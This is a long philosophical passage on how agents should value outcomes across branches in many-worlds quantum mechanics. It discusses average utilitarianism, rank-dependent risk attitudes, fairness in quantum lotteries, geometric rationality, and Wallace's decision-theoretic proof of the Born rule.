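Even when the overall average can be treated as a sum, the sum depends on A. An agent deciding between X and Y has to know whether people on other branches, or in the distant past, average more or less than 7.75, although nothing the agent does will affect them. Critics of average utilitarianism call this the Egyptology objection. They argue that whether it is good to have a child should not depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

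*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (2023) argues that views are open to objections of this kind insofar as they are not separable, whether or not they involve averages. It criticizes the philosopher Kalle Grill's proposal to average welfare within each generation and then add the averages. On Grill's proposal, the Egyptians don't affect the value of a child's life today, but the child's contemporaries still do, including people on the other side of the world whom the child will never affect. The within-branch view has the same structure, with branches in place of generations. It makes other branches irrelevant, but whether another life makes things better still depends on the Egyptians on our own branch.

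Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, uses the objection against people who reject "fanaticism", the willingness to risk a modest good for a tiny chance of an enormous one. He argues that rejecting it makes the ranking of lotteries depend on remote events that the choice does not affect, again including events in ancient Egypt. Suppose an agent limits how much value there can be by valuing a total welfare of T at T/(T + 100), which never reaches 1. The agent can add 10 units of welfare for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of adding 200. If nothing else exists, the certain gain is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.067. If 1,000 units already exist elsewhere, the certain gain is worth 0.0008 and the gamble 0.0014. The large background makes the value function almost straight over the range the agent can affect, so the agent now follows expected total welfare.

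One reply is that the Egyptians hardly matter if the background is as large as Tarsney and Thomas think. About 10^11 humans have ever lived. If all of them had been 10 units better off, the average over 6.6 × 10^17 mammals would rise by less than 0.000002, which would change only the closest decisions. But the same problem then arises for research on animals instead of research on ancient Egypt. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that average welfare in the background may be close to zero, or slightly below it, if the background consists mostly of small animals that die young, and that it could be almost anything if the background consists mostly of advanced civilizations. An average utilitarian who could find out which is true would have a strong reason to do so before having children.

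Another reply is to leave out everyone the agent could not possibly affect, such as people in the past or on branches that have already separated. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also set people with the same values against each other. Suppose two average utilitarians act in turn. The first must create either a person at 0, who will die before the second acts, or a person at −1, who will live later. The second must then add either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the first agent created the person at 0, the second ignores that person, compares averages of 5 and 6, and adds the one at 6. If the first created the person at −1, adding three people gives an average of 3.5 and adding one gives 2.5, so the second adds three. The first agent foresees this and creates the person at −1, because 3.5 is higher than the average of 3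 that would result from people at 0 and 6. Both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

A defender of non-additive preferences can also accept that remote facts matter. This is more convincing for some preferences than for others. Someone who wants a poem to survive somewhere has an obvious reason to ask about other copies, however far away they are. It is much harder to see why a child's life should be a worse addition to the world because strangers on another branch are happy. The Egyptology objection therefore seems to amount to a description of what the lover of poems wants, but it is a strong objection to caring about the overall average.

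## Risk and inequality across branches

The overall average does not reflect how evenly welfare is distributed. An agent might prefer welfare of 5 on each of two equally weighted branches to 0 on one and 10 on the other, much as a cautious investor prefers a safe return to a gamble with the same average. The investor is avoiding uncertainty about a single future, but if both results occur on different branches, the agent's preference is about inequality between people.

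### From one uncertain future to many real ones

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends caution of this kind for ordinary risks. In a podcast conversation transcribed in *Inequality Penalty*, a LessWrong post, she asked Sean Carroll to imagine a hundred possible future versions of himself. He could give each of them $1 million, or give 98 of them $1 million, one $20 million and one nothing. The second plan has the higher average, $1.18 million. Buchak thinks Carroll may reasonably put extra weight on the worst-off version, or on the best-off one, because he has one life to live and "only one of them will be actual".

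Carroll realized during the conversation that this last clause fails if a quantum device picks the result, because all hundred versions would then be actual. He had always held that many worlds make no difference to ethics, and he returned to that position when a listener raised the question again later. He said that a 1% chance of getting nothing calls for the same analysis as having a successor who gets nothing on one branch in a hundred, and that no successor has a right to complain, since their shared past self made the choice.

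Carroll may be right that someone can rank the two plans the same way in both cases, but the reasons for the ranking change. In a single world, giving extra weight to the worst-off version is prudence about one's own life. With branches, it is concern for a person who really ends up with nothing. Giving extra weight to the best-off version is a taste for adventure in a single world, but with branches it favors the richest successor over the poorest. Buchak allows both attitudes, but the second is much harder to defend once both successors exist. Carroll's point about complaints also applies only when people choose for themselves. Someone who gambles with another person's money can't tell the losers that they agreed to it.

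### Where caution enters the calculation

An agent can be cautious without having non-additive preferences. Suppose we measure how well each branch goes by a number x. The agent might apply a concave function, such as the square root, within each branch before adding:

V = w1 × √x1 + w2 × √x2 + ...

Suppose an agent scores each branch by √x, where x is the level in that branch, and averages the scores by branch weight. On two equally weighted branches, levels of 4 and 4 score 2, while levels of 0 and 9 score only 1.5 despite their higher average. The agent gives priority to branches that go badly, but its preference is still additive because each branch's score depends only on that branch. It is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer with √x as its utility.

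*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong essay that argues for dropping the axiom, misses this possibility. It correctly points out that the utility function in expected utility theory reflects attitudes to risk, so it need not match how good the agent finds each outcome. But the essay equates such a match with valuing each world independently and adding up the values. The square-root agent values each world independently and adds, even though its utility differs from x.

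A second agent might add first and apply the concave function to the total:

V = √(w1 × x1 + w2 × x2 + ...)

A larger total always has a larger square root, so this agent ranks known multiverse states exactly as it would by adding. It prefers branches worth 0 and 9 to branches worth 4 and 4. It is cautious only under residual uncertainty, when it does not know which whole multiverse state obtains, for example because the result depends on a digit of pi it has not calculated. The civilization that let a quantum measurement choose its survival plan was cautious in this way. It cared only about the total weight of the branches where it survived, and it preferred certain survival in half the branches by weight to an even chance of surviving in all or none of them.

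Neither agent objects to inequality between branches as such. An agent that does must compare the branches, so its preferences are non-additive.

### The rank-dependent rule

The economist John Quiggin proposed a rule of this kind for lotteries in 1982, and Buchak defended a version of it in her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013). To apply it to branches, list the utilities from worst to best as u1, u2, u3 and so on. Let p2 be the total weight of the branches that reach at least u2, p3 the total weight of those that reach at least u3, and so on. Then

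V = u1 + r(p2) × (u2 − u1) + r(p3) × (u3 − u2) + ...

The agent starts with the utility that every branch reaches, then adds each further gain multiplied by r(p), where p is the total weight of the branches that receive it. The function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a gain that reaches half of the weight counts for a quarter of its size, so the agent cares less about gains that only the better-off branches receive.

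The table compares this agent with the two cautious agents above. There are three branches of equal weight. The agent chooses either levels of 4 and 4 or levels of 0 and 12 for the first two branches. The third branch is background, which the choice does not affect.

| Agent | Third branch at 0: 4 and 4 | Third branch at 0: 0 and 12 | Third branch at 12: 4 and 4 | Third branch at 12: 0 and 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
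| Square root within each branch | 1.33 | 1.15 | 2.49 | 2.31 |
| Square root of the total | 1.63 | 2 | 2.58 | 2.83 |
| Rank-dependent, r(p) = p² | 1.78 | 1.33 | 4.89 | 5.33 |

The first agent always prefers 4 and 4, and the second always prefers 0 and 12. The rank-dependent agent's preference depends on the third branch. If the third branch is at 0, raising the second branch to 12 puts only one third of the weight at that level, and the agent counts that third as one ninth. If the third branch is also at 12, two thirds of the weight is at that level, and the agent counts it as four ninths.

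Separability still holds in part. *On The Independence Axiom* explains that Quiggin's theory keeps independence for gambles whose outcomes rank in the same order. The preference reversed here because the third branch moved from the bottom of the ranking to the top. A change that kept the branches in the same order would not have reversed it.

### The Allais choices as branch weights

Allais's problem consists of two choices. The first is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people take the sure million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second.

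We can treat the percentages as branch weights. Let $0 have utility 0, $1 million utility 1 and $5 million utility 2, and let r(p) = p².

| Option | Weight 0.89 | Weight 0.10 | Weight 0.01 | Expected utility | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | $1 million | $5 million | Nothing | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | Nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
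| 10% chance of $5 million | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing | 0.20 | 0.02 |

In the gamble, branches with a total weight of 0.99 receive at least $1 million and branches with a total weight of 0.10 receive $5 million, so its rank-dependent value is 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. The rank-dependent agent therefore makes the same choices as most people. An agent that maximizes expected utility with these numbers takes the gamble. No other utilities would make its choices match most people's, because the two choices differ only in the first column, where both options give $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence therefore requires the agent to choose the same way each time.

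Raising the branches of weight 0.10 from $1 million to $5 million adds 0.01 to the rank-dependent value in both choices, but in exchange the branches of weight 0.01 drop to nothing. In the first choice, that drop lowers the value by 0.0199, because it leaves those branches worse off than all the others. In the second, it lowers the value by only 0.0021, because most branches have nothing anyway.

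*On The Independence Axiom* defends the usual choices on the grounds that the sure million provides a floor, which the gamble gives up and the second choice never offered. If all the branches exist, the sure million guarantees that no successor goes without, while the gamble creates a few poor successors among many rich ones, so the defence becomes a recognizable complaint about inequality. But the essay also mentions someone who gets nothing and knows they could have had the million. An additive agent can count that person's regret, just as it can count disappointment at winning only a film. To remove the regret, we could send the money to a charity and stipulate that nobody ever learns the amount. Someone who still makes the usual choices cares about the pattern of outcomes itself, though they may find it hard to keep to their plans if the choices come in stages.

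### How much inequality matters

With r(p) = p², the rank-dependent value is the average utility of the worse of two branches picked independently at random, with chances equal to their weights. It also equals the ordinary weighted sum minus half the average gap in utility between the two branches. For the Allais gamble, the weighted sum is 1.09 and the average gap is 0.1998, which again gives 0.9901.

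An agent that values diversity can add a multiple of the average distance between branches, whereas this inequality-averse agent subtracts such a multiple. The two attitudes are compatible because the first distance measures how much the branches differ in kind, and the second measures how much they differ in how well they go. Someone could want physics on one branch and history on another, and still want both branches to go equally well.

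*Inequality Penalty* argues that if branches are real, and it is wrong to give some people more than others even when nobody ends up worse off, then it is also wrong to toss a coin and give someone a present only on heads. The post warns that the consequences could be paralyzing. Whether the coin toss makes matters worse depends on how strongly the agent dislikes inequality. Suppose both branches start at 0 and the present is worth 1. The weighted sum and the average gap both rise to 0.5. An agent that subtracts half the gap scores this at 0.25, which is still an improvement, though it would prefer a present worth half as much on both branches, which scores 0.5. The coin toss makes matters worse only for an agent that subtracts more than the whole gap. The rank-dependent rule never has this result, because r never falls as more of the weight reaches a given level.

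The rule also avoids the problem that counting branches caused for preferences for diversity. It uses only the total weight at each level, so splitting a branch into two nearly identical ones makes almost no difference.

Maximin is the limiting case, where the agent cares only about the worst branch. It assigns a value of 1 to the sure million and 0 to each of the other three Allais options. Like caring only about the best branch, it is useless if taken literally. Even if we apply it only to the results of one measurement, the agent would give up a large benefit on almost every branch to secure a tiny benefit on a branch with weight one in a billion. By contrast, with r(p) = p², the worst branch never counts for more than twice its weight.

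### One kidney and two patients

All these rules compare how well whole branches go, but fairness between people can require something else. *From Choice to Chance?* considers cases in which someone can save only one of two people, as when two patients need the same organ, and asks whether the rescuer must give each an equal chance, as many ethicists think.

Suppose two patients have equally strong claims to one kidney, and a doctor can choose between two coins to decide who gets it. A quantum coin would give the kidney to the first patient on half of the branch weight and to the second on the other half. The other is an ordinary coin that has already landed under a cup. Nobody knows which way it fell, but it shows the same face on nearly all the branches that can follow from the doctor's choice, so using it would give the kidney to the same patient on nearly all of them.

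Both coins are impartial, and neither patient has reason to expect to do better with one coin than with the other. Some philosophers would object to the covered coin even in a single world, because one patient never had a real chance of winning. If all the branches exist, the coins also differ in that the quantum coin divides the benefit between the patients, while the covered coin gives nearly all of it to one.

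The rank-dependent rule cannot capture this difference. Every branch contains one survivor and one death under either coin, so if both lives are equally valuable, all the branches go equally well. The doctor must instead compare what each patient receives in total across the branches. With two equal branches, a doctor who does this ranks giving the kidney to a different patient on each branch, in either order, above giving it to the same patient on both. No sum over branches can represent this ranking, which is also the pattern in Dai's opaque boxes.

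In *The MWI and Distributive Justice* (2023), David Papineau and Thomas Rowe argue that an Everettian should sometimes hold a quantum lottery even when people's claims are unequal. Ann and Bill have a painful disease. Ann's pain is six units a week and Bill's is four. Each week there is one dose of a drug that removes one person's pain. Over a year, giving Ann every dose would relieve 52 × 6 = 312 units, while giving her 60% of the doses and Bill 40% would relieve only 270.4. Most people would still prefer to share the doses, so Papineau and Rowe suppose that sharing adds 100 units' worth of fairness, more than making up for the lost relief.

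They then suppose that the disease lasts one week and there is only one dose. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance of the drug and Bill a 40% chance relieves 5.2 units on average, compared with 6 if Ann gets the drug. Papineau and Rowe think the lottery is a mistake if only one outcome will occur, because if Bill doesn't get the drug, having had a chance of it does him no good. They therefore reject the idea behind Diamond's objection, that a fair chance is worth something in itself, though they accept that a lottery between people with equal claims can help guard against favoritism. If a quantum lottery makes both outcomes occur, however, Bill's successors do receive some relief, as Bill did in the weekly case. The extra fairness may then outweigh the loss of 0.8 units, although Papineau and Rowe accept that this depends on the details.

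Their argument keeps the ordinary branch weights, whereas Huw Price argues that fairness between successors counts against them. It also implies that believing in many worlds can give someone a reason to choose differently from a person who believes in only one, which most Everettians deny.

### Whether anyone is treated fairly

The important difference between the weekly case and the quantum lottery is that in the weekly case, the same Bill who suffers in some weeks gets relief in others, and he can remember it. In the lottery, the successor of Bill who misses out gets nothing from his counterpart's relief. If successors on different branches are distinct persons, as Literary Hub's *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This* also maintains, the lottery leaves two Anns and two Bills, and one of each has no relief.

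The losing Ann seems to have the strongest complaint. Papineau and Rowe imagine Ann objecting to a one-world lottery by asking what good mere chances are to anybody. After a quantum lottery, the losing Ann could ask what good another Ann's relief is to her. She needed the drug more than the Bill in her branch did, and the doctor could have given it to her.

A case without branching makes the doubt clearer. Suppose a hospital on a distant planet contains exact copies of the two kidney patients. Our doctor gives the kidney to the first patient because the other hospital is giving its kidney to the copy of the second. Few people would think this is fair to our second patient. A patient who goes without a kidney gains nothing from having a counterpart who gets one, whether that counterpart is on another planet or in another branch.

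Papineau and Rowe can reply that a distant copy was never connected to our patient, whereas both successors come from the Bill who exists before the lottery, and he can care about both as his own future. On this view, the doctor is fair to the patients as they are before the split, because each has some future in which they do well. This seems to be the best case for the lottery, but it requires Papineau and Rowe's assumption that one person splits into several. On Wilson's view, branches never share a past, so each patient belongs to one branch from the start. A quantum lottery then gives each patient only a chance, and Papineau and Rowe consider chances worthless.

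An agent might also want the two patients to survive equally across the branches without claiming that this is fair to anyone. That would be a preference about the multiverse as a whole, like wanting a poem to survive somewhere. It is coherent, but it is not based on our ordinary reasons for being fair, which concern what we owe to particular people.

### Geometric rationality

The researcher Scott Garrabrant developed a general theory of such preferences under the name "geometric rationality". A later LessWrong post, *unpacking geometric rationality*, rebuilds it from its parts. The theory relies on the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 1 and 9 is 3, while their ordinary average is 5. The geometric mean is below the average whenever the numbers are unequal, and it is zero if any of them is zero.

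It would be natural to think that Garrabrant's agent violates independence because it takes a geometric mean over worlds. But if every world has a fixed positive utility, the weighted geometric mean is

G = u1^w1 × u2^w2 × ...

and its logarithm is

log G = w1 × log u1 + w2 × log u2 + ...

Log G increases with G, so this agent ranks multiverse states by log G, which is a weighted sum of log u across branches. The agent therefore maximizes expected utility, with log u as its utility, and its caution again comes from a concave function applied within each branch.

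The violation comes from taking a geometric mean over parties. Garrabrant's agent contains several utility functions, which may belong to different people or to different desires of one person. For each of them, it calculates the expected utility of a lottery in the usual way. It then takes the geometric mean of these expected utilities. With two parties of equal influence, the value of a lottery is

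V = √(EU1 × EU2)

Suppose one party values heads at 1 and tails at 0, and the other has the opposite values. The geometric mean of their utilities is √(1 × 0) = 0 if heads is certain, and the same if tails is certain. A fair coin gives each party an expected utility of 0.5, so it scores √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either of its outcomes, which no expected-utility maximizer can do. The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² can't either, because it never values a coin toss between two options above the better one. Dislike of risk and concern for fairness can thus lead to opposite conclusions about randomizing.

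The order of the steps matters, as it did for average welfare. Garrabrant's agent adds up what each party gets across all the branches, then takes the geometric mean across the parties. If it took the geometric mean within each branch first and then added across branches, its preference would be additive. In the example, each branch would then score 0, and so would the coin.

The geometric mean fits the kidney case, with the two patients as the parties. Giving the kidney directly to either patient scores 0, and the quantum coin scores 0.5. The covered coin could score either 0 or 0.5, depending on how we treat residual uncertainty. Garrabrant's definition applies to every kind of probability, and each patient has an even chance, so the covered coin scores 0.5. But we could instead calculate the geometric mean for each possible state of the multiverse and then average the results. In each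 state, one patient gets nothing, so the covered coin scores 0 in both states and 0 overall. The first method treats a fair chance as enough, as Diamond did, while the second requires real benefits for both patients, as Papineau and Rowe do.

If we measure Ann's and Bill's utility by their relief, a lottery that gives Ann the drug with weight p and Bill the drug with weight 1 − p scores √(6p × 4(1 − p)). The score is highest when p is 0.5. Ann's greater pain does not affect which lottery is best, because multiplying one person's utility by a constant multiplies every lottery's score by the same factor. To get the 60/40 lottery, we would have to give Ann 60% of the influence and Bill 40%. A stronger claim therefore has to be represented as greater influence, and the formula does not determine how much influence a given need deserves.

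### Compensation from worlds that did not happen

In Garrabrant's main example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, must choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. There is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would like much better than either city, and they will move there if he does. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but the following numbers fit his story.

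| Plan | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta for certain | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Boston for certain | 2 | 3 | 2.45 |
| California with 80% chance, otherwise Atlanta | 2.4 | 8.2 | 4.44 |
| California with 80% chance, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 4.15 |

California is worth 2 to Alice and 10 to Bob. The couple should choose Boston if California is not a possibility, but if it is, they should plan on Atlanta as the alternative, because Bob already does so well in the California worlds that the other worlds should favor Alice. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options therefore reverses their preference between the two cities, which violates independence.

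If the job falls through, Garrabrant thinks the couple should still go to Atlanta, because an updateless agent does not drop the worlds where Bob is happy in California. But Bob could object that he lost the job and now also has to live in the city he likes less. A spouse who wanted to be fair after the bad news might even think Bob deserves compensation, which favors Boston. Garrabrant answers that fairness applies to the whole plan, which was generous to Bob. This would be convincing if Bob had agreed to the plan as a bargain, but it is less convincing if the only reason to choose Atlanta is that he is happy in other worlds. If those worlds were merely possible, Bob had a chance that came to nothing, and even if they are real branches where someone with his past is happy, the Bob in Atlanta is not.

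The example shows that an updateless agent can have non-additive preferences, but not that it must have them. *On The Independence Axiom* claims that research on updateless decision theory has been converging on the view that the most stable agents may be those that violate independence. By contrast, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent will preserve its own properties over time, and sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory in which the agent maximizes expected utility. There seems to be no comparable formal theory of updateless agents that use Garrabrant's geometric means.

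## Arguments from quantum mechanics for linear weighting

Some defenders of the Everett interpretation argue that a rational agent who knows that every branch occurs must multiply the value of each branch by its weight and add the results. An agent that prefers diversity, high averages or equality across branches can accept squared amplitudes as the weights and still reject this rule. If these defenders are right, rejecting it is irrational, and quantum mechanics supports the additivity that the coexistence of branches seemed to threaten.

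The physicist David Deutsch began this line of argument in *Quantum Theory of Probability and Decisions* (1999). He imagines someone who chooses between bets on quantum measurements, and who believes quantum theory but assumes nothing about probability. Deutsch claims that such a person will necessarily decide as if the Born rule were true. He assumes that the non-probabilistic part of ordinary decision theory still applies in a quantum world, and acknowledges that this assumption is substantive. That part of decision theory includes a principle of substitutability, under which replacing one part of a game with another game of equal value never changes the value of the whole. This principle is a form of the independence axiom, so Deutsch's derivation assumes separability.

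*Quantum Probability from Decision Theory?* (Barnum, Caves and colleagues, 1999) replied the same year that Deutsch's derivation fails because it contains hidden probabilistic assumptions. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) finds a fault in Deutsch's proof for arbitrary real weights, but argues that another unstated assumption repairs it.

*Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse* (Greaves 2004) interprets the weights without requiring uncertainty. Before a measurement, the agent knows that all the results will occur. The weight of a branch measures how much the agent cares about what happens there, so Greaves calls the set of weights a caring measure. Dai also read weights as degrees of caring and thought they could be arbitrary, whereas Greaves holds that a rational agent cares in proportion to squared amplitude.

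### Wallace's axioms

The philosopher David Wallace developed Deutsch's argument into a formal proof. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace 2009) gives a version that appeared as a book chapter in 2010. Wallace returned to the proof in *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012).

Wallace claims to prove a link between an agent's bets and the weights of branches, and he thinks ordinary decision theory can't prove the corresponding link between bets and known chances. Savage's axioms imply that a rational agent must bet according to some probabilities, but an agent that assigns a probability of 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin violates none of them. We have to add a separate principle that the agent should match its degrees of belief to the known chances.

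His axioms refer to macrostates and rewards. A macrostate is a large-scale description of a branch, detailed enough that the agent does not care about anything it leaves out. A reward is a group of macrostates that the agent treats as equivalent, such as all those in which it receives a million dollars, whatever the color of the cheque.

| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | The agent can give its successors any reward. |
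| Branching availability | The agent can split its branch into branches of any chosen weights without changing the reward. |
| Erasure | The agent can destroy all records that distinguish two states with the same reward, so that both end up as the same physical state. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are all acts that differ from it by a small enough amount. |
| Ordering | The agent ranks all available acts consistently. |
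| Diachronic consistency | If every successor will find one continuation of a plan at least as good as another, so does the agent now. If some successor will also find it strictly better, so does the agent. |
| Macrostate indifference | The agent does not care about microscopic details. |
| Branching indifference | The agent does not care whether its branch splits, if every resulting branch has the same reward. |
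| State supervenience | Preferences between acts depend only on the physical states they produce. |
| Solution continuity | Small enough changes to two acts never reverse a strict preference between them. |

The first four axioms describe what the agent can do, and the other six describe what it prefers.

### The equal-weight step

The core of the proof is a symmetry argument. An agent measures the spin of a particle, and the results "up" and "down" have equal weight. Act A gives a prize on up and nothing on down, and Act B does the reverse.

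At first, the two acts lead to different physical states, because the prize goes with a different result in each. But suppose every successor then erases the record of the result, perhaps by throwing away the apparatus without writing anything down. Under either act, branches with half of the total weight now contain a prize, the other branches contain none, and no trace of the result remains. The final physical state is the same, so by state supervenience the agent is indifferent between A with erasure and B with erasure.

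The successors don't care about losing the record, since their rewards stay the same. Wallace needs branching indifference here because erasing a record may itself cause branching. By diachronic consistency, the original agent doesn't care either, so it is indifferent between A and A with erasure, between B and B with erasure, and therefore between A and B.

The argument extends to unequal weights. Suppose act C gives the prize on a branch of weight 2/3, while act D gives it on two of three branches of weight 1/3 each. The successor who gets the prize under C can split that branch into two of weight 1/3 without changing the reward. C then has the same pattern of weights and prizes as D, so the agent must find them equally good. In general, the agent must be indifferent between any two acts that give the same total weight to each reward. Wallace calls this the equivalence lemma.

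Wallace thinks this appeal to symmetry works only if every outcome occurs. In a deterministic world with a single outcome, something about the initial conditions must make a coin land one way rather than the other, which breaks the symmetry between heads and tails.

In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Mandolesi (2018) considers the proof mostly correct in form but finds problems with nearly all its axioms. He objects to erasure, for example, because producing exactly the same state would require the agent to remove every trace of the result from its surroundings as well as its memory. But Wallace relies on these traces elsewhere to explain why branches never merge again. If Mandolesi is right, the proof has a serious gap. Filling it would still not be enough to establish additivity, because many non-additive preferences satisfy the equivalence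 lemma.

### Where linearity enters

The lemma implies that the value of an act depends only on how much weight each reward receives, but it does not imply that value is proportional to weight. The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² counts a gain that reaches a share p of the weight as p² times its size. If the prize has utility 1, this agent values A and B at 0.25 each, and C and D at 4/9 each. It does not distinguish up from down or care whether a branch has split. Someone who values the variety of rewards across branches, and measures it by the total weight of each kind, can also pass the test.

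Additivity enters Wallace's argument when he constructs utilities. He measures the utility of a reward T as we measured that of Bangkok, by finding an equally good mixture of a better reward R (utility 1) and a worse reward S (utility 0). He then takes an act that gives T on some branches and replaces T there with this mixture. The agent's successors on those branches are indifferent to the change, so by diachronic consistency the original agent must be indifferent too. Repeating the replacement for each reward turns any act into an equally good mixture of R and S, in which the weight of R is the act's expected utility.

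The rank-dependent agent fails at this replacement. Suppose it values T at 0.25. It is then indifferent between T for certain and an even mixture of R and S, which is worth 0.5² = 0.25. Now suppose T has half the weight and R has the other half.

| Plan | Weight of R | Weight of T | Weight of S | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep T | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 + 0.5² × 0.75 = 0.4375 |
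| Replace T with the mixture | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75² = 0.5625 |

The agent strictly prefers the replacement, although a successor that considered only the T branch would be indifferent. The mixture leaves half of that branch's weight at the lowest level, but only a quarter of the total weight across both branches.

This agent violates only one of the six preference axioms, diachronic consistency. It ranks all acts, ignores microscopic details and splitting, and considers only the final state. Small changes in the weights change its values only slightly.

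Mandolesi traces the problem to the same axiom, which he separates into two ideas. The first is that an agent should agree with its later self, which already follows from state supervenience when there is no branching. The second, which he calls Branch Independence, is that a preference between two acts should not depend on branches where they are equally good. He identifies this as an Everettian version of Savage's sure-thing principle and notes that Wallace does not discuss it.

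Mandolesi illustrates Wallace's axiom of Branch Independence with three bets on measurements whose two results have equal weight. Bet A pays $1,000 on up and costs $100 on down. Bet B pays $1,000 on up and nothing on down. Bet C starts as B, but the successors on the down branches then play A. If an agent prefers A to doing nothing, the axiom requires it to prefer C to B. An agent that counts each kind of outcome once, whatever its weight, values A at 1,000 − 100 = 900, so it prefers A to doing nothing. But it prefers B to C, because it values B at 1,000 and C at 900. B already has successors with $1,000, so playing A on the down branches adds a loss but no new kind of gain. Mandolesi thinks that nothing in Everettian quantum mechanics makes this reasoning irrational unless we already accept the Born rule.

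### Branching indifference and counting branches

The best-known alternative to the Born rule is to treat all branches as equally probable, whatever their weights. Wallace shows that this rule cannot satisfy both branching indifference and diachronic consistency. Suppose an agent receives a prize of utility 1 if the result of a measurement is up, and nothing if it is down. With one branch for each result, branch counting gives this act a value of 1/2. Now suppose the successor with the prize makes another measurement with two possible results, which changes nothing it cares about. There are now three branches, two of them with the prize, so the value rises to 2/3. Under branch counting, the original agent should therefore want the successor with the prize to make the second measurement, although that successor has no reason to make it.

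An agent could also value having more branches for its own sake, like the agent that postponed its spa treatment until more branches existed. This preference alone violates branching indifference.

Wallace defends the axiom by appealing to physics, which gives no definite number of branches. Branching is also continuous, and mostly results from chaotic processes that nobody controls. An agent trying to maximize the number of its successors could not tell which acts would do so, and Wallace argues that it could not even approximate such a policy.

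This is a good argument against counting, but Mandolesi objects that Wallace's other axioms presuppose that agents are indifferent to branching. Wallace justifies reward availability by saying that people can always hand over envelopes of cash. But a reward in his sense includes everything the agent cares about. If an agent dislikes splitting, its successors may be unable to return to the reward it had before, because they cannot undo the split. Someone with this preference would therefore reject more than one axiom, but they would still face Wallace's point that they cannot act on that preference consistently.

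The physical argument allows preferences that ignore the number of branches. The philosopher Huw Price distinguishes counting branches from what he calls Outcome Egalitarianism, the view that every result that occurs has the same kind of claim on us, however many branches contain it. The rank-dependent rule and the average distance between branches also barely depend on that number. Branching indifference rules out the sum that rewarded splitting for its own sake, but it allows most concerns about diversity or equality.

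### The defence of diachronic consistency

The case for adding therefore depends mostly on diachronic consistency. Wallace defends it as a condition of being able to act at all. Carrying out a plan takes time, so an agent whose later selves keep reversing its decisions cannot carry one out. Exceptions occur, as when someone asks a friend not to let them order a third glass of wine, but they are rare, and we regard them as conflicts within a person. An Everettian agent branches trillions of times a second or more, so if it were generally in conflict with its successors, it could not act rationally.

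Wallace answers the objection that rational action may be impossible in a branching universe by arguing that an agent who follows the Born rule satisfies all his axioms, so at least one rational strategy is available.

This is a reasonable defence of agreement between an agent and its successors, but it supports Branch Independence only if each successor cares about its own branch alone. Suppose the rank-dependent agent's successors still care about the whole distribution. The successor on the T branch knows that the other branch has R. When asked whether to replace T with the mixture, it compares 0.4375 with 0.5625 and makes the replacement, as the original agent wanted.

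In Wallace's formalism, an agent's preferences at any point depend only on the state of its own branch, so its successors cannot take other branches into account. Diachronic consistency then requires the original agent to agree with these successors. Together, these assumptions imply separability. Wallace's argument about planning supports the requirement to agree, but it assumes that each successor's preferences depend only on its own branch.

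Real people might not keep caring about branches they can no longer affect, and such concern might cause trouble when choices come in stages. But these are objections to a particular kind of agent, and they need an argument beyond the claim that conflict with one's successors makes planning impossible.

### Price on caring about the whole distribution

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, argues that rationality cannot determine what an agent cares about. The Everett interpretation gives agents something new to care about, the whole quantum state with all its branches, and Price writes, "Where goes ontology, there a possible preference". The weighted sum gives one ranking of whole states, and an agent who ranks them differently would be irrational to maximize it. Price adds that the proof requires the agent to be indifferent between acts that lead to the same overall state,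 so its supporters can hardly dismiss preferences about such states.

In Price's main example, a shark bites off his right leg. A clinic offers to grow a copy of his left leg and attach it, with a small risk that he will lose the other leg or die. He thinks it is rational to accept. He then learns that the surgeons will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless and find a consent form on which "he" accepted the risk. This makes Price much less willing, even if he is certain to be the one with two legs. Learning that the legless twin is on a branch of very low weight does not make him more willing.

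Price explains the difference by arguing that, in a single world, we discount unlikely misfortunes because we are confident that the unlucky version of ourselves will never exist. A person on a low-weight branch does exist, and their pain is real. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) similarly argues that we lack our usual justification for ignoring other possible worlds when those "worlds" are physically real branches. Greaves suggests that a successor with lower weight is fully real, but that there is "less of" them. Price does not see why this should reduce our concern for them.

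Price also objects to adding, because a weighted sum always allows small gains for some successors to outweigh a large loss for another. He suggests that an agent might instead refuse to let any successor fall below a certain level for the sake of modest gains for others. Such an agent could still buy lottery tickets, accepting many trivial losses so that one successor is sure to win.

In a panel discussion, Greaves replied to Price that distributive justice concerns several people, whereas all the beneficiaries of an Everettian choice are the agent. Price thinks this makes no difference. A person who is about to die can care about what happens to a group of children, and decision theory applies to that concern whether or not any of them is the decision-maker. If the person then learned that they would be reincarnated as one of the children, they would not be obliged to stop treating the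 children equally.

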